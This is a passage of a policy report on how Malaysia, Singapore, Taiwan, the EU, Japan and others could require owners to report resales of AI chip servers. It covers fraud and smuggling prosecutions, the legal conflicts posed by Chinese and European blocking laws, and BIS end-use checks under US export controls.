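Singapore's export control law, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, mainly covers listed goods that leave the country or pass through it, and some brokering. It does not require a firm to report selling a server to another firm in Singapore.

Police have instead charged people with lying to suppliers. Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) describes the main case. Between November 2023 and February 2025, officers of the Aperia group allegedly told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that one of the group's companies would be the end user of the servers they were buying. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison. Police also barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million ($43 million), which one defendant allegedly bought partly with the proceeds.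 The Edge Singapore reported that Aperia denies the allegations.

In November 2026, prosecutors also charged Shi Bingzhe, a director of one company and chief operating officer of another, over 917 servers that the two companies had allegedly bought from Aperia in 41 transactions. That is six times the number of servers the Malaysian company ordered. The new charges brought the total to five people and six companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The investigation began with an anonymous tip, and prosecutors were still adding defendants more than 20 months after the first charges.

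This approach lets Singapore protect American controls without enforcing them, but it works only when someone has lied. If Dell had never asked who would use the servers, Aperia's officers would have had nothing to misstate. A supplier's questionnaire is therefore useful, because a false answer may lead to a police investigation. But if the Malaysian company had bought from Dell in Singapore and truthfully said that it would run the servers itself, it could have changed its mind and sold them two years later without deceiving anybody. Fraud law can punish a buyer who secretly planned a resale from the start, but it doesn't require owners to report resales.

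Singapore's customs officers also have fewer chip shipments to inspect than their Malaysian counterparts. Less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue came from products physically delivered to Singapore, a minister said in February 2025, though companies there were billed for much more. A distributor in Singapore can sell servers that travel straight from Taiwan to Johor. Singapore's officials can demand the distributor's invoices, but they can't inspect the servers.

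### Taiwan, the European Union and Japan

Taiwan's rules matter because so many AI servers come from there. Its Ministry of Economic Affairs runs a permit system for "strategic high-tech commodities" under article 13 of the Foreign Trade Act. The article requires permits for exports, and it also requires traders to declare the end use and end user truthfully and to get permission before changing either. That could cover some domestic sales, such as those by an importer that had declared itself the end user of controlled goods. It wouldn't cover a sale and leaseback, because the user stays the same.

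Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted companies in June 2025, but the restrictions covered only named firms, so servers could still go to other Chinese customers, according to Digital Today's *Taiwan considers sweeping controls on AI chip exports to China*. In June 2026 the government was considering performance-based limits like those in the United States and Malaysia. TrendForce reported that Taiwanese and American officials were also discussing controls on advanced chips.

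In August 2026, without waiting for the new limits, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two people from Supermicro, with illegally exporting servers containing B300 chips. (Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) puts the number charged at eight.) According to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), 74 servers reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and then Hong Kong. Some of the defendants had set up a company in Japan to help. Another 56 servers never left Taiwan.

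The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation requires a license to send listed civilian goods with military uses outside the EU. The EU added some advanced computing chips to the list in 2025. Most sales between member states need no license, but the seller must keep records and state on the paperwork that the goods would need a license to leave the EU. If a German company sold 150 servers to a French one, neither would have to report the sale. The EU already requires European owners of oil tankers to report sales to buyers outside the EU, so a similar rule for servers would not be a major change.

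Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act likewise requires permission to export listed goods, as well as unlisted goods if the exporter has reason to worry about their use. So the Osaka firm could sell the servers to a company in Tokyo without reporting the sale. Japan does have experience keeping track of goods after export. Its trade ministry has required foreign buyers of some sensitive machine tools to promise not to resell or move them without its consent, and manufacturers fit some tools with devices that lock them if moved.

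The table shows what the owner of the 150 servers would have to do under each system, assuming the servers are on the relevant list.

| Where the servers are | Sale to a local buyer, servers stay put | Sale and shipment abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Nothing | 30 days' notice, then a permit if officials require one |
| Singapore | Nothing | Permit |
| Taiwan | Permission, if the sale changes a declared end user | Permit |
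| European Union | Nothing | License to leave the EU, but usually not to another member state |
| Japan | Nothing | License |

Other governments' export controls apply almost entirely at the border. Governments designed them to stop sensitive goods from leaving, and a change of owner inside the country did not seem to matter. A host state would therefore need new rules to cover domestic sales, because stricter customs enforcement would not reach them.

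### Offering access and threatening to withdraw it

The United Arab Emirates is the best example of a government that made commitments in return for chips. It signed an AI framework with the United States in May 2025. The White House said the UAE had agreed to align its national security rules more closely with American ones, to guard against diversion, and to finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it built at home.

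In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security gave the UAE much of what it wanted. It moved the UAE into a more favored group of countries and announced that the UAE's government and certain companies could receive AI chips and servers without a license. The agency cited the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion and said the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in the United States.

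Malaysia would find this deal hard to copy. The notice also cited the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its support for Operation Epic Fury, and Malaysia can offer neither. The published terms do not mention reporting changes in ownership. Rewarding a partner with license-free purchases also removes the easiest place to put a reporting condition, so BIS then needs another way to learn where the chips go. BIS would do better to get the reporting duty into the host state's law before it waives the license.

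Congress has considered a harsher approach to chipmaking equipment. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill introduced in 2026, would give partner governments 150 days to align their controls with American ones. If they did not, the United States would extend its controls to equipment made by their companies. The most important partners are the Netherlands, home of ASML, and Japan, home of Tokyo Electron.

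A deadline might work less well for chip owners than for makers of chipmaking equipment. A handful of companies make the most advanced equipment, so agreement with two or three governments would cover most of it. Chips, however, are in data centers in dozens of countries, and a smuggler needs only one country that has refused to join.

The length of the deadline would also affect which measures Washington got from other governments. If the period began on January 1, 2027, it would end on May 31. Malaysia's 2025 directive took effect the day it was issued because the ministry already had the power to issue it. A register of domestic ownership would probably need an act of parliament, a computer system and staff, so a government with 150 days would be tempted to announce another border permit instead.

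### Why a government might join, or refuse

Malaysia initially went along with the November 2026 US rule. Johari said on November 18 that data center operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also asked for clarification of the licensing requirements and how the rule treated data center services for third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026).

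The next day his deputy promised a review of past shipments, but the review would be conducted under Malaysian law (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

The main reason to cooperate is money. Data centers accounted for RM95.8 billion of approved investment in Malaysia in the first half of 2026, almost 44 percent of the total. Bankers told Teoh that lenders had paused about half of the financing deals for new projects until Washington's intentions became clearer. One of them said that no lender would deal with a company under US investigation. A Malaysian certificate showing that all its servers were where they should be could be worth far more to such a company than the cost of filing reports.

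Singapore cares especially about its reputation. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that about 6,000 American companies operate there and that the government was discussing with the United States how legitimate businesses could keep "trusted access" to AI infrastructure, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026).

China is Malaysia's strongest reason to hesitate. Teoh cites industry estimates that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market. Some of those customers might leave if Malaysia gave the US government records from the data centers they use, and the Chinese government might object.

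Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on December 1 that Malaysia could accept American conditions on what American companies make in the country, but would not agree to terms that kept Chinese or other firms from investing there, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). A reporting duty does not stop anyone from investing, so it might fit within that limit, particularly if it applied to American and Chinese owners alike. By December 6 he was calling the chip restrictions quite worrying, though under control, and had asked two senior politicians to assess their impact, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

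The choice of design matters because of sovereignty. Singapore's leaders have said repeatedly that they do not enforce American controls, so they could hardly make American license conditions enforceable in Singapore. A Singaporean register, run for Singapore's own reasons, would be consistent with those statements.

US policy may also well lead other governments to conclude that cooperation earns them nothing. Malaysia introduced its permit in July 2025, partly to satisfy the United States, and Singapore was already prosecuting people. Yet in November 2026 both were still among the five countries whose companies need licenses for most advanced chips. The United States could reward cooperation by promising to exempt companies whose chips appear in an adequate national register, as it already exempts American-headquartered companies if certain reports are made.

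Governments also have to share information with each other. "We did ask for some information. Not all of it was forthcoming," Lawrence Wong said of the Megaspeed case. American investigators may have had good reasons to withhold it, such as protecting a source or a pending indictment. But a ministry that has waited more than a year for a supplier's records will be reluctant to share its own.

### What countries would have to agree on

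The countries' laws could differ, as long as their records matched well enough for one government to continue tracing a chip where another government's records end.

Serial numbers are the most important part. Malaysia's form records models and quantities, so nobody could tell if a company declared 150 servers and shipped 150 others of the same model. The simplest rule would list the serial numbers of both the server and the cards inside it, so officials could notice if someone had removed the cards and sold the empty machine.

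Taiwan could fill much of the register from the start by recording the serial numbers of servers as manufacturers ship them. But Malaysia, Singapore and Japan have no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, so the data might have to pass through trade offices or come directly from the manufacturers.

Governments should find it fairly easy to match their definitions of the chips, because Malaysia has already copied the American thresholds. Agreeing on which events require notification will be harder, because Malaysia counts shipments across its border, US law counts changes of end use or end user, and the CNAS draft counts changes of owner or address. A workable minimum would be a change of owner or a move to another site, with leases added if they last more than, say, a year. Without an agreed definition, the Malaysian company could sell to the Kuala Lumpur fund, the fund could sell to Osaka,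 and Japan would receive servers from a seller that Malaysia had no record of.

Companies will want to know who can read their reports. The News International's account of the Malaysian request mentions tracking shipments in a public registry, which would let any competitor see how many chips a company had bought and might also help thieves. The register should be closed to the public and leave out prices, and officials who promote trade should not have access to its data.

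A government that imposes the duty need not give BIS every owner's name. European police forces can check a DNA profile against another country's database and learn only whether there is a match, then ask for the person's details through a separate procedure. BIS could similarly submit the serial number of a server found in China and learn which country last recorded it. That country would then have a fixed number of days to identify the owner or explain why it would not. Malaysia might also want BIS to promise to warn it before using such a record to put a Malaysian company on the Entity List.

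In the sale to Osaka, for example, the Malaysian company would file the 150 serial numbers and the buyer's address with its own ministry 30 days before shipping. Malaysia would forward the record to Japan, and the Osaka firm would have ten days after delivery to confirm what arrived. If it confirmed only 148 servers, both governments would know within weeks that two were missing and who had them last. A Malaysian official could still visit the seller that month, even if it was about to close.

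The system is weakest when a chip leaves the member countries. If the Osaka firm sells to a buyer in a country that has not joined, nobody there will confirm delivery. Members could require a permit for such sales and hold back part of the price, or a deposit, until the buyer sends proof that the servers are running at the declared address. A buyer can fake this proof, as the Malaysian shell company did with its rented racks. But members could at least mark the servers as outside the register and refuse new permits to sellers whose servers repeatedly disappear after such sales.

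The Taiwanese smuggling case gives some idea of how much membership would matter. A group that included Taiwan and Japan but not Indonesia would have had a second chance to catch eight of the 74 servers that reached China. Adding Indonesia would have raised that number to 58.

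## Can local law forbid an owner to report?

A host state can withhold its own register and also make it an offense for an owner to report to BIS. The owner would then face an American penalty for staying silent and a local penalty for reporting.

Privacy laws barely affect the report in the CNAS draft because it consists mainly of serial numbers, company names, addresses and dates. However, laws that protect the state could block the entire report.

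| Law | What it restricts | Would it stop a report on 150 servers? |
|---|---|---|
| EU blocking statute | Obeying certain listed US laws | No, because US export control law is not on the list |
| Personal-data laws | Sending abroad information about living people | Only the details of a contact person |
| Data localization laws | Moving certain data out of the country | Usually not, unless the site is sensitive |
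| Swiss criminal code | Acting for a foreign state, or giving it business secrets | Probably not, if the buyer consents |
| China's Data Security Law | Giving foreign enforcement agencies data stored in China | Yes, without official approval |
| China's Decree 835 | Helping to carry out foreign measures that China considers improper | Yes, if China declares the duty improper |

### Personal data and data localization

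The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about living people, so it normally doesn't cover a server's serial number or a company's registered address. But the CNAS draft also calls for telephone numbers and a purchase order, which often names the employee who signed it. Under article 48 of the GDPR, an order from a foreign authority does not by itself justify handing over such details. The owner can avoid most of the problem by giving a switchboard number and blacking out the names. Malaysia's Personal Data Protection Act also covers individuals and not companies.

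Localization laws vary more. Some only require a company to keep a copy of its data in the country, so it could still send a copy to BIS. In other countries, the government restricts exports of data it considers important to national security. If the 150 servers worked for a defense ministry, the government might treat their address as an official secret, leaving BIS with the serial numbers but not the location. The Chip Security Act would require guidance on data laws, which could help with formats and procedures, but Commerce cannot exempt an owner from the host state's law.

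### The EU, France and Switzerland

The EU adopted its blocking statute in 1996 to resist American sanctions on foreign companies that traded with Cuba and Iran. The statute forbids European companies to comply with the US laws listed in its annex. The Export Control Reform Act is not listed, so a German company could report a server sale to BIS without breaking the statute. The European Commission can add laws to the annex, as it did in 2018 when the United States restored its sanctions on Iran, but it is unlikely to add one that merely requires companies to report sales.

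France has a broader law, which since 1980 has forbidden people to give foreigners commercial or technical information for use as evidence in foreign court or administrative proceedings. A reply to a BIS inquiry about 12 missing servers might count as such evidence, but a routine report of a sale does not.

Article 271 of the Swiss criminal code forbids anyone to perform official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission. The maximum sentence is normally three years in prison. An American official who inspected a data center in Zurich without Swiss consent would be at risk, and so might a private auditor working for BIS. A company that files its own report is much safer, since Swiss exporters routinely fill in foreign customs forms.

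The risk is greater when the information is about someone else. In 2021 Switzerland's highest court upheld the conviction of an asset manager who had sent client files to American prosecutors outside official channels. A separate provision, article 273, forbids giving business secrets to foreign authorities, and a buyer might consider its purchase of 1,200 AI chips a secret. The seller should therefore get the buyer's written consent before the sale.

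### China's data and blocking laws

Chinese law matters to three kinds of owner. Some operate chips in China, such as the H200s that BIS has been willing to license since January 2026. Some are foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Others have no Chinese parent but do business in China, as a Malaysian data center with Chinese tenants might.

The clearest prohibition is article 36 of China's Data Security Law of 2021, which bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. Violations can bring fines of up to RMB 5 million (about $700,000), according to Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021). The ban applies to data of any sensitivity, so it could cover even a serial number. It also covers data that a company volunteers, because legislators removed an earlier condition that the foreign agency must have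 requested the data, as the law firm Global Law Office (2021) pointed out.

BIS employs criminal investigators and imposes fines, so it would probably count as a law enforcement body. A data center in Shanghai would then need approval before sending it a report. Gibson Dunn (2021) noted that the Data Security Law does not say which Chinese authority gives that approval. Article 36 would not restrict the Malaysian company, because its records are in Johor.

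China's Ministry of Commerce issued its blocking rules, the *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures*, in 2021. They apply when foreign law improperly stops a Chinese party from doing normal business with a third country. The Chinese party must tell the ministry within 30 days. The ministry can then issue an order forbidding compliance with the foreign law, and anyone harmed by a company's compliance can sue the company in a Chinese court.

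The rules are a poor fit for a duty to report a sale, because that duty does not stop the sale. They would fit better if BIS made buyers wait for a receipt before taking delivery, since a Chinese seller could then say that American law was delaying its trade with Japan.

The ministry first used these rules on May 2, 2026, when it forbade compliance with US sanctions on five Chinese refineries. The order bound Chinese firms, foreign nationals in China, and Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026).

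China's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law forbids anyone to help carry out "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens and organizations. A reporting duty would be hard to call discriminatory if it applied to every chip owner in the world, but much easier if it covered only sales to Chinese buyers. China can freeze the property of foreigners who take part in discriminatory measures, and implementing provisions from 2025 made clear that this includes shares, intellectual property and unpaid invoices.

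### Decree 835

China's newest blocking law, Decree 835, is the one that best fits a reporting duty. It took effect in April 2026 and covers any foreign measure that China considers an improper use of jurisdiction abroad, not just sanctions and export controls, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026). The Ministry of Justice considers whether the measure breaks international law, whether the foreign state has a suitable connection to the conduct, and whether the measure harms Chinese interests. Once the ministry announces that a measure is improper, nobody may carry it out or help to do so.

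The ministry had used the decree twice by the end of November 2026, both times against demands for information. One concerned Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. The European Commission was investigating whether Nuctech had received unfair subsidies and wanted the emails of employees at the company's European subsidiaries. The parent company stored the emails in China. On May 15 the ministry declared the EU's investigative measures improper. Mei (2026), in *China’s Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU’s Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*, concluded that the subsidiaries had to break either EU law or Chinese law unless China granted an exemption.

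A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company could end up in the same position if its parent kept the chip inventory in Shenzhen. The subsidiary could reduce the risk by keeping its own records in Malaysia from the start. That would avoid article 36 but not necessarily Decree 835, which also covers foreigners and may apply to conduct outside China.

The other announcement, in August, concerned an EU investigation of the online retailer JD.com. According to CMS's *State Council Decree 835* (2026), Beijing objected to "extensive and unnecessary" requests for information about activities in China, not to the investigation itself, and did not specify which requests it meant. A spreadsheet about 150 servers is far narrower than a collection of employee emails. But a list of where China's most powerful computers are would interest American military planners, so Beijing would be unlikely to treat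 it as routine.

China has not declared any US chip rule improper under the decree. But its foreign ministry called the November 2026 remote access rule "long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The Ministry of Justice could ban compliance with the rule by issuing a one-page notice.

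The consequences for an owner depend on what it has in China. A Chinese tenant could sue the Malaysian company for reporting a sale that led BIS to investigate the tenant. China could also put the company on its new list of "malicious entities", freeze its property there and deny its managers visas. Mei calls enforcement against European firms with no Chinese assets "largely symbolic", and the same should be true of a Malaysian firm with none. Such a firm might worry more about losing Chinese customers than about losing a lawsuit in Beijing.

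China has also made private checks riskier. Article 13 of Decree 834, another 2026 measure, forbids collecting supply-chain information in China in ways that breach other Chinese laws. The law firm GvW (2026) warns companies not to assume such a breach is unlikely, since China's espionage and data laws are broad. A distributor would need local legal advice before sending someone to photograph serial numbers in a Shanghai data center.

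### The Siberian pipeline dispute

China is not the first government to order companies to ignore American export controls. Close US allies did so in 1982.

Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981. President Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and barred American companies from selling it equipment and technical data for refining and transporting oil and gas. The ban stopped General Electric from exporting rotors for the compressors on a pipeline the Soviet Union was building to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

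European companies could still supply much of the equipment. Several built turbines to General Electric's designs, and the French company Alsthom-Atlantique had a license to make the rotors. On June 22, 1982, the Commerce Department therefore extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to equipment that foreign licensees made with American technology, even if the technology had left the United States years earlier. The ban also applied to orders European companies had already accepted. Commerce relied partly on contracts in which licensees had agreed to follow US export rules.

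The European Communities called this extension of jurisdiction unlawful in their *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982). They argued that goods and technology have no nationality, so a company does not come under American jurisdiction just because it possesses goods or technology from the United States.

Britain and France then issued orders that conflicted with the US ban. The British trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, used the Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 to forbid four companies to comply with it. France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver the compressors it had built for the pipeline. Dresser France obeyed, and the first compressors left Le Havre on August 26. The same day, the United States barred the company from receiving American goods and technology. A federal judge in Washington refused to block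 the penalty. In September, the Commerce Department imposed a similar penalty on the British turbine maker John Brown.

Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, agreed to sell seismic equipment to a French firm, which would send it on to the Soviet Union. Sensor then said the US ban prevented it from delivering, and the French firm sued. In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982), the district court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver anyway.

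The court considered several grounds on which international law might allow the ban and rejected them all. Sensor was a Dutch company, regardless of who owned its shares. The ban served American foreign policy and did not protect the United States against a threat that would justify such a rule. The court also could not see how a Dutch company's sale of goods of non-American origin would have direct and unlawful effects in the United States.

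Reagan withdrew the ban on November 13, less than five months after extending it. He cited an agreement with the allies on a common approach to trade with the Soviet Union, though France denied having joined it.

The dispute shows the risk of relying on contracts. The licensees' promises to follow US rules gave Washington an argument for jurisdiction but did not stop European governments from giving contrary orders. If Malaysia forbade companies to report, the Singapore distributor's reporting clause would probably become unenforceable there.

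The Dutch court emphasized that Sensor's equipment had not come from the United States, so it did not decide whether American origin would have been enough. Nvidia's chips are harder to classify because they are designed in the United States and made in Taiwan. The European Communities' argument would cover them, but Bosch and TSMC have since complied with US controls on foreign-made goods.

A reporting duty should also provoke less resistance than the pipeline ban, which threatened jobs and forced companies to break contracts. The Malaysian company can report its sale and still deliver the servers. A host government would have more reason to intervene if BIS used the reports to cancel sales or put local buyers on the Entity List. Applying the duty to chips bought before it existed would also bring back the old complaint about changing the rules after a deal.

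### Foreign compulsion as a defense

A foreign ban on reporting does not automatically excuse an owner under US law. Under section 734.12 of the EAR, complying with another country's law does not relieve anyone of their EAR duties. BIS could consider the conflict when setting a penalty, but it does not have to.

The United States has its own blocking law, which BIS enforces. American companies may not answer certain questions from countries that boycott Israel, such as whether they do business in Israel, and generally must report the requests to BIS. American officials will therefore find it awkward to argue that no government may forbid its companies to give information to another government.

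In court, the owner could plead foreign compulsion. The Restatement says judges may excuse a violation or reduce the penalty if another country's law required the violation, unless a statute prevents this. The owner must have been likely to face severe penalties at home for reporting, and must have tried in good faith to avoid the conflict.

Chinese vitamin C makers won on related grounds in 2021. American buyers had obtained a price-fixing judgment of about $147 million against them, but a federal appeals court in New York threw the case out because Chinese law had required the makers to coordinate prices. The plaintiffs in that case were private companies, and a judge would be less willing to set aside a rule that the US government itself was enforcing on national security grounds.

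The good-faith test comes from *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958). A Swiss company sued to recover assets that the United States had seized as enemy property during the Second World War. The trial judge ordered the company to produce a Swiss bank's records, but the Swiss government forbade this under its secrecy laws. The company eventually produced more than 190,000 documents with Swiss permission but could not produce the rest, so the judge dismissed its case.

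The Supreme Court reversed the dismissal because the company had been unable to comply and had not acted in bad faith. But the Court did not say that Swiss law canceled the order, and the trial judge could still draw conclusions against the company from the missing records. The Court also suggested that a company would deserve less sympathy if it had deliberately sought the protection of secrecy laws.

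The case concerned evidence in a lawsuit, so it would help a chip owner only by analogy. A Chinese data center would have a decent argument if it asked for permission to report, told BIS that it had asked, and sent whatever it lawfully could. A Malaysian company would not have a decent argument if it moved its inventory records to a computer in Shenzhen a week before a sale.

American courts have since often ordered companies to hand over information despite foreign bans. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. US District Court* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the French law on giving evidence did not prevent an American judge from demanding documents. Judges weigh factors such as how important and specific the request is, whether the information is available elsewhere, and each country's interests. In 2019 the appeals court in Washington upheld fines of $50,000 a day against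 Chinese banks that refused to hand over records in an investigation of North Korean sanctions evasion.

A chip report would do well on most of these factors because it is short, specific and hard to replace. But the Chinese banks had money and accounts in the United States, and a daily fine would put little pressure on an owner that had neither.

### When a government owns the chips

Suppose a company owned by the Malaysian government had the 150 servers. According to Lawfare, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 generally protects foreign states and companies they own from civil cases in American courts, with an exception for commercial activity connected to the United States. Selling servers is commercial even when a state-owned company does it, but the connection is more doubtful because a sale from Johor to Osaka may have no direct effect in the United States. The company could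 therefore have a good defense if the US government sued it in an American court to collect a fine.

Immunity constrains prosecutors less. In 2019 they charged Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, with helping Iran evade US sanctions. The bank claimed immunity, but the Supreme Court held in 2023 that the 1976 act does not cover criminal cases. It told the appeals court to reconsider whether older common-law rules protected the bank. The appeals court decided in 2024 that they did not, because the charges concerned commercial activity. In October 2025 the Supreme Court refused to hear another appeal, according to Bloomberg's *Halkbank Rejected by US Supreme Court on Criminal Charges* (2025).

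The case against Halkbank then ended for political reasons. In March 2026 the bank agreed to avoid transactions that benefit Iran and to hire a monitor, but it paid nothing (Cyprus Mail's *Turkey's Halkbank settles US criminal case over Iran sanctions violations* (2026)). In June prosecutors asked the judge to drop the charges, citing American foreign policy interests, including efforts to free hostages and end the conflict in Gaza (Willkie's *U.S. authorities dismiss fraud, money laundering, and sanctions charges against Halkbank* (2026)). The judge dismissed the case a week later.

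If the United States would drop a major sanctions case to improve relations with Turkey, it is unlikely to prosecute a friendly government's company for failing to report a chip transfer. BIS has better leverage through licensing. Sovereign immunity protects a company from lawsuits but gives it no right to buy more Nvidia chips, so BIS can refuse its next license without going to court.

### Ways around a local ban

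The owner could report to its own government, as banks do under the tax agreements, and that government would then inform BIS. Article 36 allows this if China approves, and article 271 was partly designed to push foreign authorities toward official channels. But BIS would lose speed and control, because a ministry could take months, remove the buyer's name, or send nothing when relations with the United States were bad.

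**Reporting before shipment.** The distributor in Singapore could send BIS the serial numbers, buyer and address before shipping the servers to a country that bans such reports, so the information would never have to leave that country. BIS would learn where the chips were supposed to go, but not whether they arrived or who bought them next. If a Chinese owner later sold them to a company in Osaka, the rule could require the Osaka company to report instead. That would not work for a sale between two companies in China, because both could be subject to the same ban.

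**Advance consent.** A buyer could agree in its purchase contract that the seller may give its name and address to BIS. This would permit disclosure despite confidentiality clauses and would cover many business secrets. It is less reliable for personal data, because an employer cannot simply consent for its staff. A company also cannot waive a law that protects the state, such as article 36. Similarly, Dresser France could not rely on its parent's instructions to ignore a French order.

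The host government's own advance consent would be more useful. BIS could refuse to license a large shipment until the government confirmed in writing that its law allowed the reports. The government could still withdraw its consent after the chips arrived, and BIS would get no such confirmation for chips already there.

**Exemptions from local law.** Under China's 2021 rules, the commerce ministry must decide on an exemption within 30 days of accepting the application. An owner that sold chips on March 1 and applied promptly might have an answer before the CNAS draft's April 30 deadline, but not if BIS required a report within ten days. Decree 835 sets no deadline, and CMS found no public example of an exemption under it. Only Chinese citizens and organizations can use either procedure, so the Malaysian company could be subject to the ban with no clear way to ask for an exemption.

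**Exemptions from US law.** BIS could excuse owners whose local law forbids them to report. Squire Patton Boggs' *China Issues Its First Blocking Order* (2026) similarly suggests that companies facing conflicting demands from China's refinery order and US sanctions consider asking the US Treasury for a license. But a general exemption would give smugglers a reason to keep chips in countries with blocking laws, and governments a reason to pass such laws.

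A narrower exemption would let the owner withhold only the details that local law forbids it to disclose. The owner would have to identify the law, show that it had applied for permission to disclose them, and report everything else, even if it could say only that it had sold 150 servers. BIS could then ask Nvidia for the serial numbers and the buyer for the new address. If local law forbade even that limited report, BIS would have no report and would have to decide whether to allow that owner any more chips.

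## What has the United States done when a host government blocked checks?

A host government can let an owner report a transfer but stop American officials from checking whether the report is true. China blocked such checks for years, until BIS threatened in October 2022 to restrict the companies it could not visit. The same threat had no visible effect on Russia, whose government also supported airlines in keeping hundreds of Western planes.

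### Why a report needs checking

Suppose the Malaysian company reports moving its 150 servers to a second building in Johor. The spreadsheet would look the same if it had sent them to Shenzhen instead. BIS would then have a false address in its register and no reason to look for the servers.

Lying to BIS is an offense, but that deters an owner only if someone might find out. If officials visited 1 percent of sites a year at random, a lying owner would have about a 5 percent chance of a visit over five years. At 20 percent a year, the chance would be about 67 percent. BIS can improve these odds by choosing suspicious sites, but its officials still need access to them.

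It does so through end-use checks. Officials make a pre-license check before BIS approves a sale and a post-shipment verification after the goods arrive. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), published in May, describes the procedure. A specialist picks a shipment or company from shipping records, license files and intelligence, then notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An export control officer, usually a BIS official posted abroad, arranges a date with the US embassy and the host government. The officer visits, looks for the goods and recommends one of three ratings:

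- favorable, if the company is using the goods as it should;
- unfavorable, if there are signs of diversion or another violation;
- unverified, if the officer could not complete the check.

In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, officers made 676 checks that mainly concerned Russia or Belarus. They rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified.

A BIS officer has no power to enter a building abroad, so the company must let the officer in and the host government must allow the visit. In China, BIS arranges visits through the commerce ministry under a 2004 understanding between the two governments. Kurland (2024), in *Statement of Kevin J. Kurland*, told the Senate that BIS had 11 of these officers in nine places. The nearest to Johor was in Singapore, so Malaysia could stop a visit by refusing entry to one person.

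### Slow, unwilling or hostile governments

A government may simply be short of staff. If one official in Kuala Lumpur handles every American request, BIS can wait or ask Malaysian customs officers to read the serial numbers and send photographs.

Other governments may decline to help without forbidding the visit. The owner can then invite the BIS officer itself or pay a private auditor.

A government that shields an owner may forbid a check, warn the owner that officials are coming, or vouch for false papers. Even an owner that wants to cooperate may then be unable to.

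For the first few months, BIS may see only an unanswered request in each of these cases. It can learn more from which requests the ministry answers. A ministry that answers none is probably overloaded, while one that arranges most visits but never those to certain companies is probably protecting them.

Before BIS can hold a government to a deadline, it also needs to rule out its own delays and know which of its requests are outstanding. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), published in June, examined 642 post-shipment checks for China and Hong Kong. BIS had left 99 of them open in its case system, and nobody had carried out 23 of those. BIS managers learned this from the auditors, because the system cannot alert anyone to an overdue check. The audit did not attribute the missed checks to China.

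### The two 60-day limits

According to Kurland, then BIS's senior career enforcement official, China had not allowed a check for more than two years before October 2022. On October 7, BIS changed its regulations, and Matthew Axelrod, then its head of export enforcement, issued a memorandum setting deadlines.

*BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the two steps. If a check has not taken place within 60 days of BIS's request, the agency begins adding the company to the Unverified List. If the host government prevents the check for another 60 days after the listing, BIS begins moving the company to the Entity List. For companies already on the Unverified List, the second 60-day period started on the day of the memorandum, as Torres Trade Law also noted.

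Suppose BIS asked to visit the Malaysian company on March 1, 2027, and Malaysia refused. BIS could add the company to the Unverified List from April 30. If it did so that day, the Entity List process could start on June 29, and a majority of the interagency committee could then add the company to that list. These deadlines put pressure on a government, but they are too long to catch a smuggler, since the shell company that rented racks in Malaysia moved its chips to China within weeks.

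The Unverified List has fairly mild effects. Suppliers cannot use license exceptions for a listed company, and they must get a signed statement from it before any shipment that needs no license. Exporters in the United States must also file shipment details for all physical goods subject to the EAR that they send it. The Malaysian company already needs a license for new AI chips, so the listing would mostly complicate its purchases of ordinary equipment. Being placed on the Entity List would threaten its business much more.

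The legal basis for the second step is section 744.11(b)(4)(ii) of the EAR, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) added. It has three conditions:

- the company is already on the Unverified List;
- there is a "sustained lack of cooperation by the host government" in arranging the check;
- the committee believes that reviewing the company's transactions in advance would help prevent violations.

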